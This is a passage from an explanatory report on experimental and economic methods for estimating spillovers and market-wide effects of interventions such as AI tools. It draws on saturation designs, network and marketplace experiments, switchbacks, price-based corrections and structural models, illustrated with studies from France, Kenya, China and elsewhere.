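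Five equal groups can show whether the response to saturation is a straight line or a curve, which matters when a bottleneck appears only at high saturation. However, the slope's standard error is 0.240, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.7 standard deviations between no saturation and full saturation, which is very large by the standards of social policy. The design is also inefficient for estimating the global treatment effect, G, because 60 of the 100 clusters are at neither 0 nor 100 percent saturation. By the formula above, the standard error of G is 0.138, and matching the cluster-randomized trial's 0.087 would take two and a half times as many clusters.

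### Randomization tests

The usual standard errors are reliable when there are many clusters at each saturation, but many experiments have only a few. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for this situation. They use the known procedure by which researchers assigned the saturations to work out what results chance alone could have produced if the null hypothesis (the hypothesis under test) were true.

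Suppose there are four towns of five traders each, two at 60 percent saturation and two at 20 percent. The researchers pick two untreated traders at random in each town and average their sales. The averages are 44 and 46 in the high-saturation towns and 49 and 51 in the others, a difference of −5. Under the null hypothesis, an untreated trader sells the same amount at either saturation, so the researchers can keep the four averages, reassign the labels "60 percent" and "20 percent" in all six possible ways, and recalculate the difference each time. The six differences are −5, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 5. Only one is as low as the observed difference, so the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this low under the null hypothesis, is 1/6, or about 0.17.

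With half the towns at each saturation, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.17 for four towns, 0.05 for six, and about 0.014 for eight.

Simpler versions of the test go wrong. If the researchers redrew the whole experiment, some of the selected traders would get the tool, and the null hypothesis does not determine how much they would sell with it. If they shuffled labels between individual traders, two people in the same town could have different saturations, which the design never allows. Using every untreated trader is also not valid in general, because a town has four of them at 20 percent saturation but only two at 60 percent. Liu and colleagues avoid this last problem by fixing in advance how many traders they select in each town, at a number available under either saturation.

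They give tests for four null hypotheses about untreated people:

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection means | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's outcome differs between two saturations | At least one person experiences a spillover | Any number of clusters |
| Nobody's outcome differs by more than a chosen amount in a given direction | At least one person's spillover exceeds that amount | Any number of clusters |
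| Nobody's outcome falls as saturation rises | At least one person does worse at some higher saturation | Any number of clusters |
| The average spillover is zero | The average spillover is not zero | Large numbers of clusters |

The first and third hypotheses are easy to confuse. If half the untreated traders gain 3 from their neighbours' access and the other half lose 3, the average spillover is zero, but the hypothesis that nobody is affected is false. The second suits a regulator who wants to know whether a policy harms any bystander by more than a tolerable amount, though rejecting it does not show that the average bystander loses that much. To test the third, Liu and colleagues compare the actual assignment with many others that the design could have produced, using only people who are untreated in both. The test is conservative because it rejects only when the p-value is below half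 the usual threshold.

All four tests still assume that clusters don't affect each other and that only the number of treated people matters, so a rejection may mean that one of these assumptions is false. Liu and colleagues applied the tests to untreated schoolgirls in a cash transfer experiment in Zomba, Malawi, and rejected none of the hypotheses they examined at the 5 percent level. The experiment had few areas at each saturation, so this is weak evidence that spillovers were absent. In simulations based on the same experiment, the standard regression too often rejected true hypotheses about the limits of individual spillovers.

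Researchers often test for spillovers first and, if they find none, analyse the data as an ordinary trial. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (Yanagi, 2026) explains that this can invalidate the later tests, because the researchers have already used the same data to choose their model. The paper proposes a two-step procedure for saturation designs in which the second test accounts for the result of the first. This controls the false positive rate, but it cannot make up for an experiment that was too small to detect the spillovers.

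### Job placement in France

The best-known saturation experiment tested whether help with finding work merely moves jobs from one person to another. In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of work for about six months or more. Each caseworker had about 30 clients instead of the usual 120, and the agencies earned most of their fee only if a client found a job lasting at least six months. The evaluation covered nearly 30,000 job seekers, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials.

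Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each saturation (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent), then randomly chose that share of the area's eligible job seekers for the programme. After eight months, unemployed people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers outside the programme, and Crepon and colleagues concluded that it had "very little net benefits".

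In slides with the same title, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) had earlier reported results for unemployed job seekers after six months. The outcome is whether a person had a long-lasting fixed-term contract, and the figures are in percentage points.

| Comparison | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned and not assigned, same areas | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| Not assigned, programme areas and 0% areas | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
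| Assigned, compared with 0% areas | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

The results for men resemble the traders' example. An individual-level trial would have found a gain of 5.1 points, which is large given that only about 17 percent of men in the control group had such a contract. More than three-quarters of that difference arose because untreated men in the same areas did worse. Men in the programme were only 1.2 points ahead of men in areas without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Women showed no sign of displacement, which Crepon and colleagues called surprising.

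The bottom row leaves out the people whom the programme displaced, so it is not the global treatment effect. In an area where half the eligible job seekers were assigned to the programme, the combined figures imply about two jobs gained for each one lost, which agrees with the rough calculation in the slides. For men alone, the same arithmetic gives more jobs lost than gained. This arithmetic assumes that the effects are equal at every saturation, and the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about men.

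Displacement was worst in areas with weak labour markets, as theory predicts. Untreated men there lost 5.5 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.7 in stronger markets. The published article also reports more displacement where eligible job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. A trial of a job-search tool during a boom may therefore reveal little about displacement in a recession.

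Even the areas at 100 percent were far from full saturation of the labour market. Only eligible graduates could take part, and they also competed with other job seekers whose losses the experiment did not measure. Many of those assigned never enrolled. The estimated effect of taking part was a little over twice that of being assigned, which implies that somewhat more than 40 percent of the assigned unemployed took part. Crepon and colleagues asked whether they had "the right labor market" and noted that displacement spread over a large market could be too small to detect.

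### Cash transfers in Kenya

A later experiment in western Kenya found spillovers in the opposite direction. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a charity's one-off payments of about 1,000 US dollars to more than 10,500 poor households. Each payment was about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. The experiment covered 653 villages in 68 groups. The researchers randomly assigned 33 groups to high saturation, with two-thirds of the villages treated, and 35 to low saturation, with one-third treated. In treated villages, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, received the money. At its peak the programme added more than 15 percent to the treated villages' annual income.

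The randomization chose villages within groups, not households within villages, so it could not separate the effect of a household's own money from the effect of its neighbours' money. There were also no groups at 0 percent saturation. The average village has seven others within two kilometres, and people trade across administrative boundaries. Egger and colleagues therefore mainly used a regression relating each household's outcomes to the amount of money paid out in its own village and in rings around it. They used the random assignment to isolate the part of these amounts that was due to chance. The table gives annual effects per household in dollars adjusted for local prices.

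| Outcome | Treated minus control villages | Total effect on the treated | Total effect on the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | +294 | +339 | +335 |
| Revenue of local businesses | −30 | +322 | +237 |

For spending, "treated" means households that received money, and the first column compares them with eligible households in control villages. For businesses, "treated" means those in treated villages. Business revenue rose by about 65 percent in treated villages and 48 percent in control villages, because customers spent their money in both. A simple comparison between villages would not detect these gains, since the difference of −30 is well within the margin of error. The same comparison works much better for household spending, because most of the gains among non-recipients went to households that were too well off to qualify and so were not in the comparison group.

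Non-recipients spent 13 percent more than they would have without the programme, roughly the same increase as recipients. The money came mostly from higher wages, as local businesses sold more and paid more for labour. Non-recipients did not fund the spending by selling assets or borrowing, and gifts from recipients were negligible.

The transfers caused average inflation of only 0.1 percent, and the average price effect stayed below 1 percent even in the months when the most money arrived. If prices had risen sharply, non-recipients would have been worse off and much of the apparent growth would not have been real. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity, since a typical non-farm business had only about two customers an hour and could serve more without hiring anyone.

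Adding up the effects on households and businesses, they estimated a multiplier of 2.5, so each dollar transferred raised local economic output by about $2.50 over 29 months. This is the average of two estimates, 2.58 based on spending and 2.47 based on income. Its standard error is 1.39, so a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 5. The evidence against a negative multiplier (p = 0.03) is stronger than the evidence that the multiplier exceeds 1 (p = 0.14 for the average of the two estimates, and 0.07 when tested jointly). The positive effects on non-recipients are much better established than the size of the multiplier.

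### Leaks, short horizons and shared effects

The Kenyan results show that leaks between clusters can hide an effect completely. They can also distort the estimates in a saturation experiment with pure controls. If competition from treated towns reduced sales in the traders' 0 percent towns from 50 to 49, the researchers would estimate a global treatment effect of 2 instead of 1, and a spillover of −2 instead of −3. When spillovers have the same sign as the direct effect, as in Kenya, leaks usually make researchers underestimate the total effect.

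Using larger clusters reduces spillovers between them but leaves fewer clusters, which makes the estimates less precise. Cai and colleagues studied a model in which people affect each other both within and across clusters. The best design in that model may include intermediate saturations, so a cluster-randomized trial is not always best. Choosing those saturations well requires some knowledge of how strongly people in different clusters are connected.

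Most experiments also end before everyone has finished responding. The French programme's benefits had faded by the later surveys, so an evaluation that stopped at eight months would have been too favourable. Egger and colleagues had little direct evidence on the early months, when recipients probably spent the most, because their household surveys began around nine months after the transfers started. When they excluded the first nine months, the multipliers fell to 2.07 and 1.44. Spending was still higher two years after the transfers, which suggests that the full multiplier might exceed their estimate. Over a longer period, new businesses might open, workers might move to the area, and competition might reduce the early gains.

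No choice of saturations can reveal an effect that every cluster shares. Suppose giving the pricing tool to every trader in the country would start a national price war that cut each trader's weekly sales by 4. An experiment in a few hundred towns would be too small to start the price war. An experiment across the whole country might start it, but sales would fall by the same amount in towns at 0 percent and at 100 percent, so the loss would cancel out of the comparison. Either way, the researchers would report a gain of 1, when the true effect of universal access is a loss of 3. An experiment on an AI tool could miss effects in the same way if they pass through a national wage or an online marketplace that serves every town.

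In Kenya, Egger and colleagues could not rule out small price rises across the whole study area, though the price changes they detected were very local. The money also came from foreign donors and was tiny compared with the national economy. A government that paid every poor household in Kenya would have to tax or borrow, and the central bank might raise interest rates in response. The experiment was large enough to measure how a district's economy reacts, but its multiplier does not apply directly to a national programme.

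## How are spillovers estimated when people cannot be split into separate groups?

A saturation design needs clusters that do not affect each other, and social networks and online markets rarely contain any. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) gives figures for the social networks of several American universities. In Caltech's network of 762 people, the average person had 44 contacts. On average, 64 percent of the network was within two steps of a given person, meaning a contact or a contact's contact, and 96 percent was within three. In the University of Chicago's network of 6,561 people, 34 percent was within two steps and 87 percent within three. Any division of such a network into clusters separates many people from their contacts.

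If researchers know roughly who affects whom, they can still estimate spillovers by comparing people whose contacts, by chance, received different amounts of treatment.

### Exposure mappings

Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, treated each person's outcome as a function of the treatments that everyone in the population receives. The possibilities range from the usual no-interference assumption, under which only a person's own treatment affects her, to the case where a change in anyone's treatment could affect her. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, developed a method for the cases in between. Their exposure mapping is a rule that uses a person's position in the network to reduce the full list of who has the treatment to the part that affects her. That part is her exposure, which here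 includes her contacts' treatment as well as her own.

Suppose four market traders could get an AI pricing tool. Ada knows Ben, Cleo and Dev. Ben and Cleo also know each other, and Dev knows only Ada. Each trader sells 50 a week if nobody has the tool. Having the tool adds 9 to a trader's weekly sales, and every trader loses 6 times the share of their contacts who have it. The researchers give the tool to Ada and Ben.

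| Trader | Has the tool | Contacts with the tool | Weekly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | 1 of 3 | 50 + 9 − 2 = 57 |
| Ben | Yes | 1 of 2 | 50 + 9 − 3 = 56 |
| Cleo | No | 2 of 2 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| Dev | No | 1 of 1 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

Traders with the tool sell 12.5 more on average than those without it, but the direct effect is 9 and the global treatment effect is 3. The simple comparison exceeds the direct effect because Cleo and Dev happen to have more contacts who have the tool. A researcher who knows that spillovers depend on the share of a trader's contacts who have the tool can recover the right numbers. Ada and Ben both have the tool, but Ben's share is higher by a sixth and he sells 1 less, so a full share must reduce sales by 6. Cleo's sales then imply a starting level of 50, and Ada's imply a direct effect of 9. The earlier comparison of Copilot users by their coworkers' access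 relied on a similar mapping.

All this depends on choosing the right mapping. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that an ordinary trial also uses a mapping, one in which only a person's own treatment affects their outcome. If Ada's tool lowered prices across the town, a mapping based on her contacts would miss the loss to everyone else. In an earlier version of his paper, Manski (2010) found that random assignment generally reveals nothing about these effects when some people are "leaders" who may affect the entire population. A dominant online platform that adopts AI might be a leader in this sense.

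### Unequal chances of exposure

Real traders do not all start from the same sales, and those with many contacts are more likely to know someone with the tool. Suppose the tool has no effect on anybody. A hundred well-connected traders have four contacts each and sell 60 a week, while a hundred others have one contact each and sell 40. The researchers toss a coin for each trader. On average, the groups look like this:

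| | At least one contact has the tool | No contact has it |
|---|---|---|
| Traders with four contacts (sales of 60) | 93.75 | 6.25 |
| Traders with one contact (sales of 40) | 50 | 50 |
| Average sales | 53.0 | 42.2 |

The researchers would find a spillover of almost 11 where none exists, and a larger sample would not help.

Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each person by one divided by her probability of receiving the exposure she received. A well-connected trader had a 1/16 chance of having no treated contact, so each one without a treated contact counts 16 times, and the 6.25 such traders represent all 100. Average sales are then 50 in both columns. Researchers know these probabilities because they designed the lottery. For a complicated network, they can simulate the lottery thousands of times and count how often each person receives each exposure.

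Weighting works badly for rare exposures. If a trader has ten contacts, the probability that she and all of them get the tool is 1 in 2,048, so one such person would have an enormous influence on the estimate. Researchers must leave out a trader with no contacts, because she can never have a treated one.

Recentring is an alternative. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (Borusyak, Hull and Munro, 2026) combines it with a linear model of spillovers. The researcher takes each person's actual exposure and subtracts the average exposure that person would have over all possible lotteries. A trader with four contacts would have two with the tool on average, so she scores +1 if three have it and −1 if one does. A trader with one contact scores +0.5 or −0.5. These scores depend only on luck, so well-connected traders' higher sales no longer bias the estimate. The method avoids extreme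 weights, but it estimates a slope. To predict the effect of universal use from that slope, the researcher must assume that outcomes change linearly with saturation.

### Graph-cluster randomization

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, describe an ideal experiment as comparing two parallel universes, one in which everybody has a service and one in which nobody does. People whose contacts are split between the treatment and control groups experience neither condition. They therefore propose dividing the network into clusters of closely connected people and tossing one coin per cluster. If a person and her ten contacts fall into three clusters, the probability that all of them get the service is 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 2,048 with a separate toss for each person.

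Ugander and colleagues proved that when researchers randomize people one by one, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of contacts each person has. If researchers randomize well-chosen clusters instead, the variance grows only linearly, as long as the number of people within reach does not rise too steeply with each further step through the network.

Researchers must also decide how many of a person's contacts need the service before her outcome can be used to estimate what would happen if everyone had it. Requiring 80 percent rather than all of them leaves more people to study, but biases the estimate if the remaining contacts' lack of the service affects her outcome. If a tool replaces meetings only when the whole team has it, for example, an 80 percent rule could miss the effect entirely.

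LinkedIn's experience shows how hard it is to find good clusters. Its engineers wanted to know how changes to what viewers see affect the people who create posts. They randomly divided creators into two arms and assigned each viewer to the arm whose creators that viewer interacted with most. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) reported that 20 to 30 percent of interactions still crossed between arms. When 30 percent cross, treated viewers supply 70 percent of the interactions that treated creators receive and 30 percent of those that control creators receive. If creators respond in proportion to these shares, the difference between the arms is only 40 percent of the full effect.

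Discarding the 85 percent or so of creators with the most ties crossing between arms hardly helped. It left 338,577 of 2.2 million creators but reduced crossing only from 30.0 to 28.7 percent, because viewers the discarded creators had shared with others still crossed between arms. A newer method removes the creators with the most crossing ties in stages and reassigns their viewers each time. This brought crossing below 10 percent, low enough for the experiment to detect at least 80 percent of a proportional effect. Grouping creators with similar audiences before randomizing reduced crossing by roughly another 56 percent. Su and Yan also correct for the remaining bias, though the correction depends on assumptions about the network, and they reweight the results because the remaining creators are not typical. The method excludes the creators with the largest audiences from the start, so it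 provides little information about effects that pass through them.

### Randomizing both sides of a market

In a market with buyers and sellers, researchers can randomize just the buyers or just the sellers. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work in which randomizing the scarcer side reduced bias. When sellers are plentiful, for example, one buyer's extra purchases leave enough for the others, so there is little interference in an experiment that randomizes buyers. But neither design measures spillovers on both sides.

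*Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) proposes separate lotteries for buyers and sellers. Suppose a freelancing platform tests an AI assistant that helps a client and a freelancer agree on a job. The platform turns the assistant on only for pairs in which both were drawn. If it draws two of four clients and four of eight freelancers, the 32 possible pairs form four sets of eight. The spending figures below are invented.

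| Client drawn | Freelancer drawn | Assistant | Average spending per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On | 12 |
| Yes | No | Off | 9 |
| No | Yes | Off | 10 |
| No | No | Off | 10 |

Three sets of pairs go without the assistant. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024), a later paper with the same title, explains that randomization makes these sets comparable beforehand, but spillovers can make them differ afterwards. Here the second row is 1 lower than the fourth because clients with the assistant moved some spending away from freelancers who lacked it. The third row shows no such loss on the freelancers' side. If these effects are additive, the assistant raises spending within a pair by 3 (from 9 to 12) while other pairs' access stays fixed. If the diversion also grows in proportion to saturation, it would reach 2 when everyone has the assistant, and the global treatment effect would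 be 1.

The design relies on an assumption that *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) calls local interference. A pair's outcome can depend only on its own treatment, the share of sellers treated for that buyer, and the share of buyers treated for that seller. This excludes longer chains of effects, such as a busy freelancer turning away a client, who then bids up another freelancer's rate. If people affect each other only through prices, economists can use evidence on supply and demand instead. The design also requires researchers to switch the treatment on for one pair and off for another, which they can do with a platform feature but not with a general chatbot that a freelancer uses for all her work.

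### Switching a whole market on and off

A switchback experiment gives the whole market the treatment in some periods and withholds it in others, in random order. Everyone has the same access at any moment, so competition within the market does not distort the comparison. The experiment estimates the global treatment effect in the short run, but it cannot show how much of that effect comes from a person's own access.

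The main danger is carryover, when one period's treatment affects the next. If an AI tool fills freelancers' diaries on Monday, they can accept less work on Tuesday, when the tool is off. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies markets in which such effects die away at a steady rate. With a standard design, the error falls only as T<sup>−1/3</sup>, where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the error would fall as T<sup>−1/2</sup>, and an experiment four times as long would be enough. Discarding data from the start of each period, while the market is still adjusting, brings the rate close to T<sup>−1/2</sup>.

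Switchbacks also provide fewer independent comparisons than their volume of data suggests. A platform that randomly turns a tool on or off each day for four weeks may record a million transactions, but it has only 28 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a test that is valid even with so few assignments, provided that researchers know how long carryover lasts and that people do not act in anticipation, as a freelancer might by postponing work because she expects the tool back tomorrow. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) suggests running a series of experiments to measure how long carryover lasts.

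For many AI systems, carryover may last too long for these methods to work. People keep skills they learned from AI after they lose access, and wages or the number of firms may take years to adjust. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchbacks when carryover is large, switching is expensive, users or regions interact in complex ways, or the system is changing fast.

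### Designs that maximize the spillover signal

Assigning treatment by a separate coin toss for each person provides little information about spillovers, because most people end up with about half of their contacts treated. For someone with ten contacts, the treated share has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If a single toss decided for all ten, the standard deviation would be 50 points. But assigning large groups together reduces precision, as it does in cluster trials.

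Borusyak and colleagues derived designs that balance these concerns. The researcher first chooses how strongly unexplained differences between people might be correlated. The method then finds the assignment probabilities and the estimator that give the most precise result in the worst case. In the most cautious version, the ideal correlation between two people's assignments equals the overlap between the sets of people they affect. The table shows the gains in effective sample size, or how much larger the usual experiment would have to be to match the new one, in simulations based on three real experiments.

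| Experiment | Compared with | Gain for the spillover | Cost to the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance lessons for Chinese rice farmers | Individual coin tosses | 44–84% | Not estimated |
| Deworming in 49 Kenyan schools | A coin toss per school | 106–237% | Effective sample up to 21% smaller |
| Cash transfers in Kenya | The saturation design | About 100–250% | Worst-case variance at most 25% higher |

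A gain of 100 percent reduces the standard error by 29 percent, and a gain of 250 percent reduces it by 47 percent. In the cash-transfer simulations, Borusyak and colleagues limited the variance of the direct effect estimate after finding that the unrestricted design increased it much more. A 25 percent higher variance is equivalent to losing a fifth of the sample. That seems a good trade for a team that can already measure the direct effect well, as many teams running AI trials can.

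The most aggressive version of the method produced even larger gains in most of the deworming simulations. But its confidence intervals contained the true spillover much too rarely, and in one case it reduced the effective sample size for estimating the direct effect by 56 percent. The simulations generated outcomes from a linear model, the kind the method assumes. Researchers also need a map of the network before they start. The method can also target the global treatment effect if the response to saturation is linear.

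### A chatbot for hospital patients

*Directional AI Advice* looked for spillovers through doctors, using two stages of randomization with each doctor as a cluster. At a public hospital in Sichuan, China, the researchers randomly assigned 179 doctors to an "exposed" group of 117 or an "unexposed" group of 62. For a month in mid-2025, half of the appointments that patients booked online with exposed doctors came with access to a medical chatbot, while no patients of unexposed doctors got access. The analysis covered 11,666 visits to exposed doctors and 6,010 to unexposed ones.

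Among patients of exposed doctors, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, against an average of 87 percent. It raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, against an average of 23 percent. Both changes match the advice of the chatbot, which usually warned about medicines but recommended tests freely.

To find out whether doctors had changed their general habits, the researchers compared patients without access who saw exposed doctors with patients who saw unexposed doctors. Clinical outcomes were similar in the two groups. For example, 21 to 22 percent of visits in both included a test.

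But each exposed doctor had only eight or nine visits from chatbot users on average, or 998 of the 11,666 visits in total. The margin of error for the testing rate is also large, at about 1.5 points, more than half of the direct effect, even before accounting for the similarity among patients of the same doctor. A moderate spillover could therefore have gone unnoticed.

If exposed doctors passed on what they learned to unexposed doctors, that could also have hidden a spillover. *Directional AI Advice* considers this unlikely, since doctors work in separate rooms and unexposed doctors' prescribing stayed stable. The unexposed doctors also saw some patients who had used AI. In a survey, they estimated that 16 percent of their patients had used some AI tool before the visit, while exposed doctors estimated 25 percent.

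### AI assistance in three-way negotiations

Spillovers are harder to avoid in bargaining, because each person's gains depend on what others offer and accept. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in 81 groups of three. The value of each colour differed between players and was private. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided whether to accept. A player's AI could therefore change the offers the others received, the chips left to trade, and what players could infer about each other's values.

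Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of AI assistance in each. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" acted for the player. In each game, all three players had access to the same form, and each chose on every turn whether to use it.

Zhu and colleagues measured gains as a share of the largest total gain possible for the group. Groups in an earlier study without AI achieved 0.537. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084 (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons), while the Advisor and Coach made no clear difference. Players who never used the Delegate for a proposal gained 0.218 each, 21.6 percent more than the average of 0.179 in the earlier study (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). The Delegate's users gained slightly less, at 0.201 each.

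One explanation is that the Delegate's better offers helped everyone in the game. Trades that players proposed without AI also created more value in Delegate games than in the others. But non-users chose not to use the AI, and may already have been better negotiators. Zhu and colleagues cite the Advisor games as evidence for this. Those games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted trades, of similar quality, yet non-users there did no better than players in the earlier study. The earlier study was also a separate experiment with different participants, which may explain some of the difference.

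The experiment also could not separate the effect of a player's own AI from the effect of the other players' AI, because the whole group always had access. Randomly giving access to none, one, two or all three members of each group would have separated them. The game hid from players whether an offer came from AI. Zhu and colleagues warn that players who knew might bargain more defensively, and the benefits to others might disappear. If everyone had a Delegate, players would have good reason to suspect that any offer came from one.

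## How do economists extrapolate from a trial to a whole market or economy?

Economists estimate what would happen if a whole country adopted an AI system by combining data from trials and surveys with a theory of how markets respond. Experiments can't show this directly, because there is no second, identical country without the system. Munro and colleagues use the least theory, assuming little more than that people affect each other only through prices. Structural models also specify how people make decisions and how firms turn labour into output. The simplest method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the saving on that work. It needs very little data, but it assumes that markets already put labour and capital to their best use.

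### Correcting a trial for price changes

Excess demand is the quantity buyers want minus the quantity sellers offer, and the price settles where excess demand is zero. If a treatment leads people to sell more, excess demand falls below zero at the old price. The price then drops until excess demand is zero again, and the lower price affects everyone, treated or not.

Three quantities determine the size of this effect. Let Δz be the treatment's effect on a person's own excess demand at the current price. Let z′ be the change in average excess demand when the price rises by one unit, and y′ the change in the average outcome when the price rises by one unit. If saturation goes up by a small amount ds, excess demand changes by Δz × ds, and the price must change by an amount dp that cancels this:

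Δz × ds + z′ × dp = 0, so dp = −(Δz / z′) × ds

The price change alters the average outcome by y′ × dp. Per unit of saturation, this gives what Munro and colleagues call the indirect effect:

Indirect effect = −y′ × Δz / z′

When the price rises, people buy less and offer more, so z′ is negative and the indirect effect has the same sign as y′ × Δz. A treatment that increases supply makes Δz negative. Sellers earn more when prices are high, so their y′ is positive and they lose from the indirect effect. Buyers' y′ is negative, so they gain.

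The imaginary illustrators from earlier can serve as an example. When half of them have AI, a picture sells for 40 dollars. Those with AI sell 20 pictures a month and the others sell 10, so a trial finds a gain of 400 dollars. AI adds 10 pictures to what an illustrator offers, which makes Δz equal to −10. Suppose each extra dollar on the price cuts demand by half a picture per illustrator, so that z′ is −0.5. The average illustrator sells 15 pictures, so an extra dollar on the price raises average income by 15 dollars, and y′ is 15:

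Indirect effect = −15 × (−10) / (−0.5) = −300

The corrected estimate is 400 − 300 = 100 dollars, which exactly equals the global treatment effect only because demand in this example follows a straight line and the trial took place at half saturation. When hardly any illustrators have AI, the same calculation gives 500 − 200 = 300 dollars, three times the true effect. Munro and colleagues explain that researchers cannot determine the global treatment effect from a single market without further assumptions, because prices under universal treatment may be far from any the experiment produced.

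Researchers can measure Δz in an ordinary trial by comparing how much treated and untreated people buy and sell, but they can't measure z′ or y′ because everyone faces the same price. Munro and colleagues therefore add a second lottery, which gives each buyer and seller a small random discount, fee or bonus. Suppose a platform randomly adds or subtracts 40 cents from the price that each buyer pays and each illustrator receives. Buyers who pay the higher price order 0.4 fewer pictures per illustrator, and dividing by the 80-cent price difference gives a z′ of −0.5. Illustrators who receive the higher price earn 12 dollars more on their 15 pictures, and the same division gives a y′ of 15. The additions and subtractions balance, so the market price hardly moves.

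Munro and colleagues suggest price changes of 1 or 2 percent, large enough for people to notice but too small to disrupt the market. However, halving the price change doubles the standard error of the indirect effect, and the trial then needs four times as many participants to regain the lost precision.

### A simulated market for freelance work

Munro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated freelancing platform with equal numbers of suppliers and customers. A supplier takes a job if the price exceeds her costs, and takes a second job 30 percent of the time. A reminder from the platform raises that to 70 percent. Solving the model for a very large market gives these averages, in arbitrary units of money:

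| Who gets the reminder | Price of a job | Jobs per supplier | Revenue per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Half: suppliers without it | 1.40 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Half: suppliers with it | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Everybody | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

A trial in the half-treated market estimates that the reminder raises a supplier's revenue by 0.22, or 31 percent. Sending it to everyone raises revenue by only 0.05, or 6 percent, because customers buy the extra work only at a lower price. Munro and colleagues report that the trial's estimate is more than triple the global treatment effect. The formula gives an indirect effect of −0.17, and adding this to the trial's estimate gives a corrected estimate of 0.05.

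The correction is right on average but imprecise. In 10,000 simulated experiments with 2,000 participants each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.06 for the direct effect and 0.05 for the indirect effect. If the two errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the corrected total is about 0.08, which is larger than the total. A platform of that size would learn that its trial was misleading, but not whether the reminder raises suppliers' revenue. It would need roughly ten times as many participants, with price changes of the same size, to find that out.

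*A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* relates such gaps to two long-standing ideas in the theory of demand. When only some sellers have an advantage, they can draw buyers from the others, which economists call a substitution effect. When every seller has it, there are no disadvantaged sellers to draw buyers from, and total sales grow only if buyers want more at the new price, which is a scale effect. An individual-level trial in a competitive market can therefore find a large gain that is mostly substitution.

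### When prices carry the whole spillover

The correction's most important assumption is that people affect each other only through prices the researchers observe. Munro and colleagues give an example where this is plausible, from an experiment by Filmer and colleagues on a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines. Children in families that received the money became healthier than similar children in control villages, but children in families that did not qualify became less healthy. In remote villages, recipients bought more eggs, the price rose, and other families' children ate less protein. The price rise explained a significant part of the harm.

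Much of what AI changes has no price, so the correction misses effects such as employers losing trust in cover letters, queues of papers growing longer, or colleagues sharing useful prompts. Researchers with several separate markets could test for such effects by giving AI to more people in some markets than in others, then checking whether the difference in price explains the whole difference in outcomes among people without AI. Any remaining difference must come through some other channel. The correction also assumes that no single participant is large enough to move the price, so it does not suit markets dominated by a few big firms.

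*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) extends the approach to auctions and to matching systems that ration places by a rank cutoff instead of by price. The researcher knows the allocation rule exactly and can rerun it on reweighted data from one market, so the method does not need random price changes.

### Structural models and the tuition subsidy

Universal access to AI may push prices and wages well outside the range that any experiment has covered. A structural model describes the decisions behind supply and demand, so economists can use it to calculate what people would do at prices nobody has seen.

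The tuition study by Heckman and colleagues is the classic example. Earlier researchers had predicted the effect of a national tuition subsidy by comparing college enrolment in places with different fees. But a few more graduates in one place barely change graduates' wages across the country, whereas a national subsidy might add enough graduates to change them. Heckman and colleagues modelled an economy in which several generations live side by side. People in the model differ in learning ability and initial skills, decide whether to attend college, build up skills at work and save. Firms produce output from capital and from the labour of graduates and non-graduates, who have different skills. The model matched American data on enrolment, the capital stock and wage growth over a career.

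The 500-dollar subsidy mentioned earlier raised college enrolment by 5.3 percent with wages fixed, and by 0.46 percent when wages could adjust. These are percentages of existing enrolment. About 45 of every 100 people attended college without the subsidy, so it added 2.4 people per 100 with wages fixed and 0.2 when they could adjust.

A simple loop shows how strong the wage response must be. Suppose every 1 percent rise in enrolment lowers graduates' wage advantage by enough to put off k percent of students. The final increase, x, then satisfies

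x = 5.3 − kx, so x = 5.3 / (1 + k)

For x to equal 0.46, k must be about 10.5. Lower pay for graduates then cancels about nine-tenths of the subsidy's appeal.

The proportion appears similar in the published figures for a much larger subsidy of 5,000 dollars. This table gives changes in the value of lifetime income, in thousands of 1995 dollars.

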